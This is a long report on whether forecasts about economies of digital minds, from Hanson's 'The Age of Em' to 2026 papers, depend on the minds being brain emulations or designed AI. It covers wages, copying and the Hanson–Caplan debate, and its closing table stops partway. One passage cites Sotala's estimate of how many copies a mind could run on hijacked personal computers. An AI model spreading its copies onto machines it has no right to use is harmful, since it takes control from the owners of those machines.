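# Which forecasts about societies of digital minds hold whether the minds are emulated or designed

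## Two kinds of digital mind and how to sort forecasts about them

A digital mind is software that does the kind of work employers now hire people to do. Economists and futurists have tried to work out what a society would be like if digital minds did most of its work: what wages they would earn, how fast output would grow, how firms would divide up tasks, and what the minds themselves would want. Some of these writers assume the minds are computer copies of human brains, while others assume they are artificial intelligence (AI) of the sort companies already build and sell. A forecast derived for one kind of mind may fail for the other, and nobody can be sure which kind will do most of the work, so it matters how much each forecast depends on the kind its author assumed.

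In this report, "mind" does not imply consciousness. Caviola and Saad (2025) use the term more narrowly in *Futures with Digital Minds*, for which they asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The wider sense is more useful for questions about wages and firms, because a software accountant would compete with human accountants whether or not it felt anything.

### Emulations, designed minds and what they share

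An emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Making one would require a scan of the brain, models of brain cells and very fast hardware.

To scan a preserved brain, technicians would cut it into extremely thin slices and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then follows every nerve cell from slice to slice to map the cells and their synapses, the junctions where one cell passes signals to another. This map, called a connectome, shows which cell connects to which but not how a cell responds to incoming signals, so the cell models have to supply that. The simplest model in common use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up its incoming signals, lets the total drain away over time, and emits a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*,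 an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the scan to the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers that training produces. On that comparison, the cell models correspond to the code that turns those numbers into behaviour.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that a human-scale model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 billion billion operations per second. Memory and the speed of moving data between chips limit such models more than arithmetic speed does.

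The same paper separates emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal dynamics. The paper's minimum for a brain emulation is a model that covers nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate map of the synapses, distinguishes types of cell, and runs at the timescale on which neurons fire. Forecasts about society need a slightly different standard, based on behavior over time. An employer cares whether the copy of a good engineer is still a good engineer after five years at the job, not how faithful its internal dynamics are. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a standard of this kind, requiring a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales. A model could meet all the paper's minimum conditions and still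 fail to meet this standard.

A designed mind, which some writers call de novo AI, is an AI that engineers build or train without copying a particular brain. The leading examples today are large language models, networks whose weights start out roughly random and change during training until the output is useful. Some cases fall near the border between the two kinds. Stanford University plans a "digital twin" of the human brain, an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Despite its name, it counts as designed because it would blend many people's data and copy nobody's synapses.

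Both kinds of mind are software. At any moment, a running program's state is a finite set of numbers in a machine's memory. Anyone with access to the machine can save those numbers, send them to another machine and load them there, and the mind continues from the same point with the same skills and memories. Exact copying, backup, pausing and transfer are all versions of this operation. Speed varies with the hardware, because a faster machine finishes the same computation sooner. All of this holds whether the numbers came from a scan or a training run, and forecasters' longer lists of digital advantages mostly start from these properties. The template is the scanned or trained mind from which the copies are made.

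Both kinds also need a machine to run on, and so both have a running cost: the hardware, energy, cooling and space that one digital mind needs per hour of work. Suppose a machine costs K, lasts H hours, uses e in energy, cooling and space each hour, and runs n minds at once. The running cost is then

(K/H + e) / n

To use invented figures, if a machine costs 50,000 dollars, lasts 50,000 hours, costs a dollar an hour to operate and runs four minds, each mind's running cost is 50 cents an hour. The template is a separate, one-time cost. Running cost is the digital counterpart of subsistence, the food and shelter a person must earn to keep working for long. A digital mind that earns less than its running cost loses money for whoever pays for it.

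### Where each kind stands in late 2026

Designed minds are already in wide economic use, and companies sell access to them by the task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that recent systems moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. But the paper, written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, leaves open how many kinds of mental work will still need people.

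Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. The table shows the scale of the problem. Its figures for the worm, the mouse and the human come from Zanichelli and colleagues, as does the neuron count for the fish. The fish's synapse count comes from *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova, Herrera and colleagues, 2025). The fly's figures come from *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), an account of the male fly map that appeared in September 2026.

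| Species | Neurons | Largest map at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole nervous system, about 6,200 synapses |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | brain and front of the spinal cord, 30 million synapses |
| Fruit fly (adult male) | over 166,000 | brain and nerve cord, 125 million synapses |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
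| Human | about 86 billion | about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, 0.00007% of the brain |

The map of the male fly has more neurons than any other complete map so far. A map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord came out in *Nature* a few months earlier. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* reports that 155 people spent 38.6 person-years correcting the software's errors in that map, which has about 160,000 neurons. At that rate, a human brain would take some 20 million person-years. Automation will have to do nearly all of this work, and it has already cut costs greatly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost of mapping one neuron at about 16,000 dollars in 1986 and projects that it will fall to about one dollar by 2030. Even at that price, mapping one human brain would cost about 86 billion dollars.

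A map is also only a starting point, and in 2026 several groups tested how much it could achieve on its own. In March the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of the fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a simulated body. The virtual fly walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and began to eat. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* also reports a plan to emulate a mouse within two years. Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest than the headlines. The engineers chose by hand how signals from the brain should steer the body, and used controllers already trained to imitate a fly's walk. The model also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

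A stricter experiment followed in October. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the female map into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons, set every parameter to a previously published value, and let the network control a simulated fly among walls and sources of odour. The fly reached 95% of the sources. When the team shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections and their signs, the fly reached 18%. When they replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2%. The particular wiring of a fly therefore accounts for a good part of this behaviour, but not all of it. Of 15 pathways whose role biologists know from living flies, seven met the criteria the team had written down in advance. Some of the others failed because the map omits electrical connections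 between cells and the background activity of a living brain.

Larger models exist, but they are further from being copies. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a mouse cortex that a team simulated in November 2025 on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The largest mapped piece of mouse brain holds about 120,000 neurons, so most of the simulation's wiring cannot have come from a scan of any one mouse.

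Specialists disagree about the main obstacle to brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is a lack of data, above all recordings of living brains. Nobody has yet recorded 95% of any animal's neurons individually, and the best attempts cover about 80% of the brain in the zebrafish larva and half of the neurons in the worm. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, argued in December 2025 that building working models from the data and validating them is now the harder problem, and that no validated model exists even for an animal with a few hundred neurons. The October fly experiment gives some support to both views. The wiring data were good enough to produce behaviour, and the gaps showed up only because biologists had decades of results on real flies to compare the model with. Nobody will have a comparable set of results for the human brain soon. The Allen Institute's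 *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, reports estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish, and a few decades for a human.

Designed minds are thus well ahead of emulations. Most of the experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed also expected the first digital minds, in the survey's narrower sense, to be machine-learning systems and not brain simulations. This report covers emulations mainly because the most detailed forecast of a digital society, the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, assumes them. In Info-Tech Research Group's 2026 interview *Robin Hanson*, he explains that he chose emulations because the space of possible AIs is vast, whereas a copied human brain is a kind of AI whose abilities and inclinations are already familiar. Hanson puts the chance of the book's scenario at 1% or more, and half expects it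 to arrive later than he had hoped. Readers who think designed minds are far more likely still have to decide which parts of such a forecast to keep.

### The sorting test

To sort a forecast, we can list its conclusion and every premise used to derive it, then replace one kind of mind with the other throughout and check whether each step still follows. The forecast is robust if the derivation works for both emulations and designed minds, and mind-dependent if it works for only one of them.

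The test sorts forecasts by their arguments, not by whether their conclusions are true. A robust forecast can still be false, and if one of its premises fails, it may well be false for both kinds of mind. A mind-dependent forecast can also come true for the other kind of mind, but predicting that would require a different argument.

Five premises are enough to sort most of the forecasts in this literature. The list was made for this comparison. No forecaster proposed it, and another author might sort the forecasts differently.

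1. Copying: anyone who holds a trained digital mind can duplicate it exactly, skills included, for far less than the training cost.
2. Cheap computing: the running cost of a digital mind is low compared with a human wage, and keeps falling.
3. Substitution: digital minds can do nearly all the jobs that people do.
4. Competition: many firms or minds compete for the same work, and nobody limits the number of copies or holds prices well above cost.
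5. Humanlike motives: digital minds want, fear, tire and form attachments much as people do.

Some of these premises are easier to establish for emulations than for designed minds. An accurate emulation of an accountant can keep accounts, so substitution follows almost automatically for emulations, at least in desk work. For designed minds, a forecaster has to show it job by job. Copying a person also means copying humanlike motives, whereas a designed mind has whatever dispositions its training gave it, and we need evidence to tell how far these resemble ours. Competition depends on markets and laws, and has little to do with whether a mind was emulated or designed.

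Once one worker is trained, training more is forecast to cost little. If training one mind for a job costs T and each copy costs k, then the cost per trained worker for N copies is T/N + k, which approaches k as N grows. If training costs a million dollars and a copy costs ten, a thousand workers cost 1,010 dollars each and a million workers cost 11 dollars each. This forecast is robust because the calculation is the same whether T pays for teaching tax law to an emulated accountant or for a training run in a data centre.

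The forecast that workers will want holidays with old friends is mind-dependent, because its derivation needs humanlike motives. It assumes that an emulation remembers the friends its original had before the scan, tires of work as that person did, and misses those friends. The argument fails for a designed mind such as a language model, which had no youth in which to make friends. If a language model does tire or miss anyone, the cause is something in its training that the derivation doesn't cover.

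Copying and cheap computing, taken alone, support only forecasts about cost. To get from the cost of a worker to wages, growth or the size of firms, a forecaster must also assume that digital minds can substitute for human workers and that their suppliers compete. Every economic forecast about digital minds relies on these two assumptions somewhere, often without stating them. A million free copies of a chess program would not change nurses' wages, because the program cannot do a nurse's work. And if a single company owned the only template able to do legal work, it could rent out each copy for slightly less than a human lawyer's salary. The low running cost would then raise the company's profits but barely lower the price of legal advice.

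A forecast can also fail by holding only for designed minds. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. Better hardware contributes a factor of about 1.5, and better algorithms, which reach the same result with less computation, about 3. Over ten years, a fourfold annual fall would reduce the cost of a billion-dollar workload about a millionfold, to roughly a thousand dollars. An emulation would gain just as much from better hardware, but it is much less clear that it would gain from better algorithms. Engineers may replace the inner workings of a designed mind as long as the results remain good, whereas an emulation has to preserve the dynamics of the brain it copies. Neuroscientists may discover details that a model can safely leave out, which would also lower the cost, but nobody has yet measured such a trend. Hardware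 improvements alone would cut the running cost of an emulation by a factor of about 58 in ten years.

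## The view that copying and cheap computing do most of the work

Some forecasters think the main features of a digital society follow once people can copy a capable worker exactly and the machines that run the copies keep getting cheaper. They think it matters little whether the workers are emulations or designed minds. Robin Hanson took this view in his first formal work on the subject.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) covers both AIs and uploads, an older word for emulations. His 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, had considered emulations separately because computers might match the brain's computing power before anyone knew how to program them with human intelligence. The 1998 paper treats the two kinds of mind as one input to production. The argument depends on the machines being able to substitute for human labor rather than complement it. Hanson concluded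 that economic growth could speed up tenfold or more, while wages and consumption per mind could fall as fast as computer prices.

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a later version of the paper, makes it clearer why one model can cover both emulated and designed minds. Hanson describes AI research and uploading as two routes to machines that can do human jobs, then adds the labour of all such machines to human labour in a single total. The rest of the model consists of quantities, prices and rates of technical progress. Investors pay for a new machine mind if its wages will repay them, whether the machine is autonomous and pays off a debt or belongs to the investors.

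Hanson's model uses four of the five premises. He assumes that the number of machine minds can grow as fast as the demand for labour, which is the copying premise, and that computer prices fall steadily. Substitution is part of his definition of machine intelligence, and competition sets wages at whatever one more worker adds to output. The model doesn't use the premise of humanlike motives, so its forecast is robust by the sorting test. But copying and cheap computing account for most of the forecast only because Hanson has already assumed substitution and competition.

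Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson made the case in words and said he expected emulated minds. He thought copying the brain offered the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century. The first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, but the first copy might cost only millions and the millionth perhaps thousands or less. Employers would train a few machines intensively and copy the best trainees. These copies would matter because human time and attention are the economy's one permanent shortage, and about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages.

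Hanson wrote that his conclusions "do not much depend" on whether machine minds are more commonly illegal workers, slaves of their owners, free minds who rent their hardware and face eviction if they cannot pay, or free minds who owe money and face repossession. In every case, he expected human labour to stop earning most income, the owners of land and of machine-building firms to get richer about as fast as the economy grew, and machine wages to fall to the cost of running the machines. He also thought a ban would not prevent this without global and draconian enforcement, because the profits would sustain a black market.

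An example shows why legal status might make so little difference. Suppose a mind costs $0.50 an hour to run and its work sells for $2. An owner gains $1.50 an hour from each extra copy. If the minds are free, a lender can pay for a new copy and collect up to $1.50 an hour in repayments. Either way, someone has a reason to make more copies until the price of the work falls close to $0.50. A free mind could refuse to be copied, but one willing mind can supply any number of workers, and Hanson expects investors to pick the few people who are most flexible, cooperative and productive.

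Hanson made this claim about legal status, a narrower matter than the kind of mind, but his reasoning also applies to designed minds because the lender and the owner consider only cost and revenue. Other parts of the IEEE Spectrum article apply only to emulations. Hanson predicts that the machines will fall in love, gossip and commit crimes because they are emulations of humans. He also expects the change to be sudden because emulations would match human abilities across a wide range of tasks at once.

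Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagines in his 2021 essay *The Duplicator* a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies whoever walks into it. He thinks this ability "alone" could bring unprecedented growth, and that either digital people or advanced AI could provide it. He argues that more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output supports more people. That loop broke when richer families began having fewer children, and copying would restore it. The economy might then double every year or even every month.

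The word "alone" is too strong, because the machine in the comic strip copies people, who can already do every human job, so the example implicitly includes substitution. Still, the argument shows how someone can accept the economics of a digital society and reject most of the detail. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky calls Hanson's book on emulations "overly specific" in many places and does not expect a real world of digital people to have much in common with it. The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about growth without discussing emulated brains or motives. They conclude that if machines can build more machines, growth rises dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, though wages could rise or fall.

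### Which advantages an emulation would have

Hanson's argument depends on machines that can match human workers. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Kaj Sotala (2012), then at the University of Helsinki, asks what might let machines do better than humans. He sorts the advantages into hardware, self-improvement, cooperation and freedom from human handicaps. He often comments on emulations and designed minds separately, so the survey is useful for checking how much the two kinds share.

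An emulation has the advantage of serial speed in full. On a machine that does each step twice as fast, it would think twice as many thoughts per second, and a mind only 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month of thinking time each year. Parallel power, which comes from adding processors, helps an emulation only partly. By Amdahl's law, n processors speed up a program by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

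where f is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel. If f is 0.9, a thousand processors give a speedup of just under ten. Sotala suggests another use for the extra processors, which is to hold more in working memory or follow more trains of thought at once. Engineers might build a designed mind to do this, but an emulation would keep the original person's working memory until somebody worked out how to enlarge it.

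Self-improvement mostly favours designed minds. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved about 43 million times between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 coming from hardware and roughly 43,000 from algorithms. A designed mind that uses standard algorithms could swap in better ones. An emulation could improve itself to some extent by imitating the effects of drugs or neurosurgery on its model neurons, or by trying changes on thousands of copies and deleting the ones that got worse. But it could hardly add new mental modules, such as a sense for computer code that works as vision does for objects, because designing one would take an understanding of the brain that isn't needed to build an emulation. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) likewise assumes that nobody can usefully reorganise an emulated brain beyond a limited set of tweaks.

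Copying can partly replace redesign as a way to keep workers motivated. An emulation would get bored and tired, whereas a designed mind might never do so, but an employer could save the emulation while it was rested and keen, run it until it flagged, then delete it and start the saved version again. Each restart would also erase whatever the worker had learned during the shift.

An emulation has the full cooperative advantage of copying. Raising a child in the United States cost 216,000 to 252,000 dollars over 18 years, by an estimate Sotala cites, while a digital mind can copy itself for the price of access to hardware. The number of copies the hardware can run depends on how much computing each mind needs. Sotala calculated that a mind needing 10¹³ operations per second could run 12,000 copies of itself on a large network of hijacked personal computers, if each computer were a hundred times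 as powerful as those of 2012. That network would supply about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is too few to run even one emulation at human speed, because Sotala's range for an emulation starts at 10¹⁸.

Sotala suggests that engineers could build perfectly cooperative minds by giving them no self-interest and a single shared goal. An emulation could be like this only partly, and only if the original person had the right temperament. Someone who thought deletion was acceptable as long as other copies survived might make large sacrifices for the group, but Sotala grants that emulations in general might cooperate no better than people do now. The philosopher John Danaher, who discussed the survey for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, doubted that perfect cooperation would be simple to achieve in designed minds either. He argued that some self-interest might be useful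 to any very intelligent machine, and that even ants do not cooperate perfectly.

Experiments on language models support that doubt. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the standard game, the eight newer models defected almost every time. When the researchers gave the other player a similarity score of 100%, six models always cooperated, but GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 still defected. The models played for separate payoffs, so the result applies best to copies that work for rival employers. Copies in one firm with a shared goal would have less reason to defect. Training also seems to matter a great deal. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality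 but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%, and the company that trained a model explained more of the variation than the model's size or reasoning ability did.

Communication and skill transfer follow the same pattern as self-improvement. Emulations would have part of the advantage in communication, because copies of one person would rarely misunderstand each other, and Hanson thinks emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. They would hardly be able to pass on single skills. Nobody knows how to transfer just a person's knowledge of tax law from one brain to another, so an employer who needed it would have to copy the whole accountant.

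Sotala's last group consists of human handicaps, such as answering an easier question than the one asked, or believing whatever is socially convenient. An emulation would share nearly all of these, since an accurate copy of a biased person is biased. It could try to edit them out, while a designed mind might never have had them. Sotala adds that people instinctively model other minds as human and would therefore misjudge a designed mind. They would find an unmodified emulation much easier to predict, which would put it at a disadvantage in a contest with humans but probably make it more attractive to employers.

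Sotala points out that most of these advantages depend to some degree on minds being easy to understand and modify. The exceptions are serial speed and copying, the two advantages that an emulation has in full. Its owner can copy, speed up, pause or delete it without knowing how it works inside.

### Six advantages from 2026

Genewein and colleagues' *From AGI to ASI* includes a shorter list, limited to advantages that grow with computing power. The paper compares AI with biological intelligence and does not assess emulations, so the verdicts in the table extend its six headings to them.

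| Advantage | Would an emulation have it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Partly | A faster emulation reads faster, but still reads as a person does |
| Internal processing speed | Partly | Faster steps help fully; extra parallel thinking would need changes to the mind |
| Working memory and memorisation | Hardly | It keeps the limits of the original brain, though it can look things up |
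| Substrate independence | Fully | It can move to any machine that runs the model accurately |
| Lossless replication | Fully | A copy includes the memories as well as the program |
| Sharing of experience | Hardly | Nobody knows how to merge what two copies of a brain have learned |

Present language models take in several books within seconds. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would need 36 seconds to read a book that takes a person ten hours. Hanson expects hardware cost to rise in proportion to speed, so that emulation's hardware would cost roughly a thousand times as much as hardware for human speed.

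Emulated and designed minds differ most in how they can share experience. Genewein and colleagues note that identical AI instances can average their gradient updates, the small changes each instance's experience makes to its weights. A thousand instances could thus learn from a thousand jobs and all end up with the combined result. If a thousand emulations of one engineer did those jobs, each would remember only its own. They could tell each other what happened or replay recordings, but each would need time to listen. In a blog post, *Who Care About Econ Errors?*, Hanson doubts that simple modifications would let human minds share thoughts in depth, and is even more sceptical that productive emulations would typically work that way.

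An accurate emulation would learn on the job as its original did, which would give it an advantage over present designed minds. Current training produces models with frozen weights, and Genewein and colleagues count continual learning from experience among the problems that researchers are still working on. If an employer copied the emulation after a year's work, every copy would have that year's experience.

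The two lists are 14 years apart. Sotala wrote about emulations and a hypothetical AI that might read its own design documents, whereas Genewein and colleagues could draw on large language models already in use. Both lists include copying and speed, which is some evidence that these advantages do not depend on a particular design. The evidence is modest because both lists start from what any software can do, and they agree less on advantages that involve a mind's inner workings.

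### From shared properties to shared outcomes

Anyone who forecasts a society from a list like this has to argue that both kinds of mind have some property, that the property makes a certain arrangement possible, and that the arrangement will therefore appear whichever kind arrives. The last step is weak, because an arrangement can be possible without anyone bringing it about. Danaher made a related complaint about Sotala's survey, calling the links from the advantages it lists to an intelligence explosion or a disaster for humans "a little sketchy".

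In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) tried to estimate how many AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence will exist by 2050. Shiller concluded that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on their number, and that people's interest in such systems, comfort with them and sense of needing them will matter more. If so, chips could become cheap enough to run many more such minds than anyone wants, and a forecast based on hardware alone would be too high.

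Defenders of this view can reply that competition spreads practices that save money, even ones most people dislike. A few firms will try such a practice, and copying lets them grow to serve the whole market. One example is spreading the cost of training over many copies, which saves money with both emulations and designed minds. The reply is strong wherever the cheaper arrangement is obvious and nobody can forbid it.

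This view is a much weaker guide to how the minds would organise themselves. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear what societies of superintelligent AIs would look like, and suggest three possibilities. The AIs might form huge collectives of nearly identical members that constantly share knowledge, or a shifting market of very different specialists and generalists, or they might live in a virtual world and care about the physical one mainly as a source of computing power. All three are compatible with the same six advantages, but they don't suit both kinds of mind equally well. Emulations could trade in a market as people already do, but they could hardly share experience, which the collective relies on.

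## The view that most of the detail depends on humanlike minds

Hanson's 1998 growth model needed no psychology. *The Age of Em* (2016) covers swearing, courtship, religion and retirement, which he could not have predicted from a model built from quantities and prices. He got this detail by assuming that the workers would be copies of human brains, so what social scientists have learned about people should apply to them too. In Info-Tech Research Group's 2026 interview, he said he had crammed the book with detail to prove it could be done. In his view, if a hundred books about the future are worth writing, one of them should cover a scenario with a 1% chance of happening.

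Much of the detail this method produces may not apply to designed minds. Critics have also asked whether it would hold for emulations, since the people employers chose to copy might be very different from most people.

### From a copied brain to a society

In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Fitch interviewed Hanson about his method. Hanson defines a scenario with a few assumptions, then applies ordinary results from many fields to it. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation and emulations that are hard to modify, and he describes the new era once it has settled down, not the transition to it. When nobody knows why people do something, Hanson assumes that they will keep doing it. For example, scholars still dispute why people swear, so emulations will probably swear too. He compares his simplifications to looking for lost keys under a lamppost, and puts the odds of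 a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes a typical calculation from Hanson's book in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Book Review* (2016). While people work, their mental performance falls by about 0.1% a minute, and rest restores about 1% a minute. Ten minutes of work therefore require a minute of rest, so breaks take up roughly a tenth of the working day and come an hour or two apart. Hanson concludes that employers would divide much of the work into tasks of about an hour and give them to "spurs", copies made for a short job and then deleted or retired. Both emulated and designed minds could supply spurs, since both can be copied. But the figure of an hour comes from measurements of tired people, and the calculation gives no reason to think that a language model would need breaks at the same interval.

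Some of the book's longer arguments start from robust premises but then rely on human psychology. Hanson thinks that farming societies used religion and pressure to conform to keep people hard-working and obedient, and that these pressures have weakened over the past few centuries because people have become rich enough to ignore them. Emulations would earn little more than their running cost, so he expects them to feel the old pressures again and return to farmers' values, with more respect for honour, hierarchy and religion. A designed mind might earn just as little, but it would adopt farmers' values only if it reacted to poverty as people do.

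The unit of this society is the clan, which Hanson defines as all the copies of one original human. He expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages, and each to go by a single name, such as John. Their members would be about as elite as today's heads of state and Olympic champions. They would tend to be married, religious and conscientious, because productive people today tend to be. Clan members would trust each other more than families or identical twins do, so each clan would borrow money, bear legal liability and negotiate pay as a unit. To stay united, it would keep its members from arguing or competing with each other. It might coach them through a voice in the head, using statistics on how similar copies had fared.

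Hanson derives his predictions about private life in the same way. An emulation that made a spur, or short-lived copy, would think of the spur's end as a part of its own life that it had chosen not to remember, not as death. Most emulations would be sure of their place in their clan, so they would build their sense of self around their job and team. Religions would have to decide what a copy's death or sins meant. Emulations would not need sex to reproduce and might suppress it, but Hanson expects romance to persist. "Open-source lovers", whom anyone could copy as a partner, would guarantee everyone a relationship of at least a certain quality. If employers wanted more workers of one sex, couples could cope with the imbalance by running at different speeds. Most emulations would work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experienced and spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds. Because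 anyone could buy speed, they would show off by talking cleverly rather than quickly.

The political scientist Paul Musgrave admired the attempt but called the details "(amply) debatable". His review, Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, treats the book mainly as showing what social science can contribute to thinking about the future. That seems fair, but it doesn't settle which details a reader should drop first.

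### Whom would employers copy?

Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, published ten criticisms of the book on Econlib in June 2016. The sixth concerns Hanson's favourite argument, that emulations will do X in situation Y because humans usually do and emulations are copies of humans. But Hanson also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little private life who serve without complaint. If they did, he argues, roughly the opposite of most of the book's detail would happen.

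Caplan's objection applies even if brain emulation produces perfect copies. A copy would have the motives of its original, but somebody still decides whom to copy, and a copy of an unusually docile person might have little interest in clans, churches or lovers. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, Caplan concludes that emulations and other AIs would differ only modestly in practice, and that talk of emulations' love lives is silly.

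In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that people have already varied a great deal. Between 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Employees today accept more open ranking at work than most foragers or farmers would have. Yet historians still understand the people of the past by analogy with the present. Emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than today's workers, but he thinks an analogy with people today would still be useful.

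Caplan also suggested that owners would threaten emulations with pain. Hanson replied that such threats seem to help only with routine physical labour, and that they do not drive the few hundred most productive people alive, who are his model for emulations. Caplan objected that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, feared for their lives and produced a bomb quickly. He added that terror would work better on emulations than it did on slaves, because an employer with thousands of copies of one person would know far better what to demand. A slave-owner who doesn't know what each slave can do will set some quotas too high and punish people who did their best.

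The point about information is good, and Hanson can't easily dismiss it because it depends on copying. But Caplan supports the wider claim with only one historical case. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson reports that he read up on the economics of slavery and found no reason to expect that all emulations would be slaves, and even less reason to expect that they would lack human personalities. He adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned expect others to treat their copies decently, or somebody has to kill them against their will. Caplan answers that most humans would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them, and their makers would decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in.

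Alexander reaches a conclusion much like Caplan's, but for a different reason: he thinks employers would alter whomever they copied. An emulation has no body to suffer side effects, so an employer could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to one brain region at all times, or take control of the emulation's reward centres. Researchers could test such changes on thousands of copies and restore any that went wrong. Alexander expects the results to be "effectively inhuman", parts of an economy that no longer serves anyone. He compares Hanson's emulations, who still fall in love and go on holiday, to the human pilots in *Star Wars*, who are there for the sake of the story even though the technology would make them unnecessary. He calls Hanson's book fascinating and "probably wrong".

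In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that human habits survive because they are useful. Breaks raise productivity even among well-motivated workers, and a wandering mind notices hidden problems. People who attend only to their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help to maintain. He expects competition to favor repairing and reusing these parts of the mind, because starting again would be harder. As an example, he notes that Alexander writes long essays on top of a demanding full-time job, and says an employer would want to copy him more or less as he is.

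Hanson's reply is plausible for emulations, at least while nobody knows how to rebuild a brain. That might remain so for some time, partly because emulation, as he says, is like porting software, which an engineer can move to a new machine without understanding how it works. But the reply is no reason to expect the same habits in a designed mind, which has no evolved need for breaks or friends. If Hanson is right, the social half of the book is reliable only for emulations.

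### Five pages at random

Hanson did not think docility mattered much for most of the book. In *My Questions For Bryan*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he asked what fraction of academics would have done a better job than he had. Caplan answered that if employers copied robot-like people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of the book's details were wrong. Hanson then challenged him to check five random pages.

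Caplan limited the draw to the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and a random number generator picked pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. He quoted 23 passages from those pages and commented on each in *Hanson's Predictions* on Bet On It. The table lists all 23 in order, and its last column shows which of the sorting test's five premises each argument needs, along with anything else it needs. Neither economist sorted the passages this way, and another reader might well sort a few of them differently.

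| Page | Hanson's forecast | Caplan's answer | What the argument needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | Stronger competition makes the economy grow much faster | Reasonable, if "much faster" means a few percentage points a year | Competition |
| 189 | Less product variety helps innovations spread | No: rich humans will want more variety | Competition |
| 189 | Denser cities promote innovation | Unclear what would count as a city | Substitution, and delays over distance |
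| 189 | Copied teams let better firms displace worse ones | Agrees | Copying, competition |
| 189 | Most innovation comes in small steps, in use | No: the innovators would be too alike | Substitution |
| 216 | Crime and disease cost less, as computers can be secure | No: computer viruses could replace germs | Minds that are software |
| 216 | Virtual meetings cut congestion, so cities grow | No: telecommuting has done little so far | Minds that are software |
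| 216 | A few huge cities hold most emulations and merge with nations | Free-trade zones, perhaps, but no mergers | Minds that are software |
| 216 | Larger cities allow more social complexity | Very vague, but accepts it | Too vague to sort |
| 241 | Knowing that upsets were part of the clan's plan is a comfort | No: only failing their owners would upset them | Humanlike motives |
| 241 | Clans that serve very large labour markets must be large | No: there would be no clans | Copying |
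| 241 | Copied teams keep their friends but must share or duplicate their parks | Cannot judge | Humanlike motives |
| 241 | Mass-market and niche workers both live differently from us | Very vague, but accepts it | Too vague to sort |
| 304 | Members of large clans feel secure in who they are | No: they would have little personality | Humanlike motives |
| 304 | Clans discourage open disagreement so that copies feel like one person | No: they would hardly disagree | Humanlike motives |
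| 304 | Each clan keeps a recognisable look | No, for the same reason | Humanlike motives |
| 304 | Emulations stay loyal to brands | Very vague, but accepts it | Humanlike motives |
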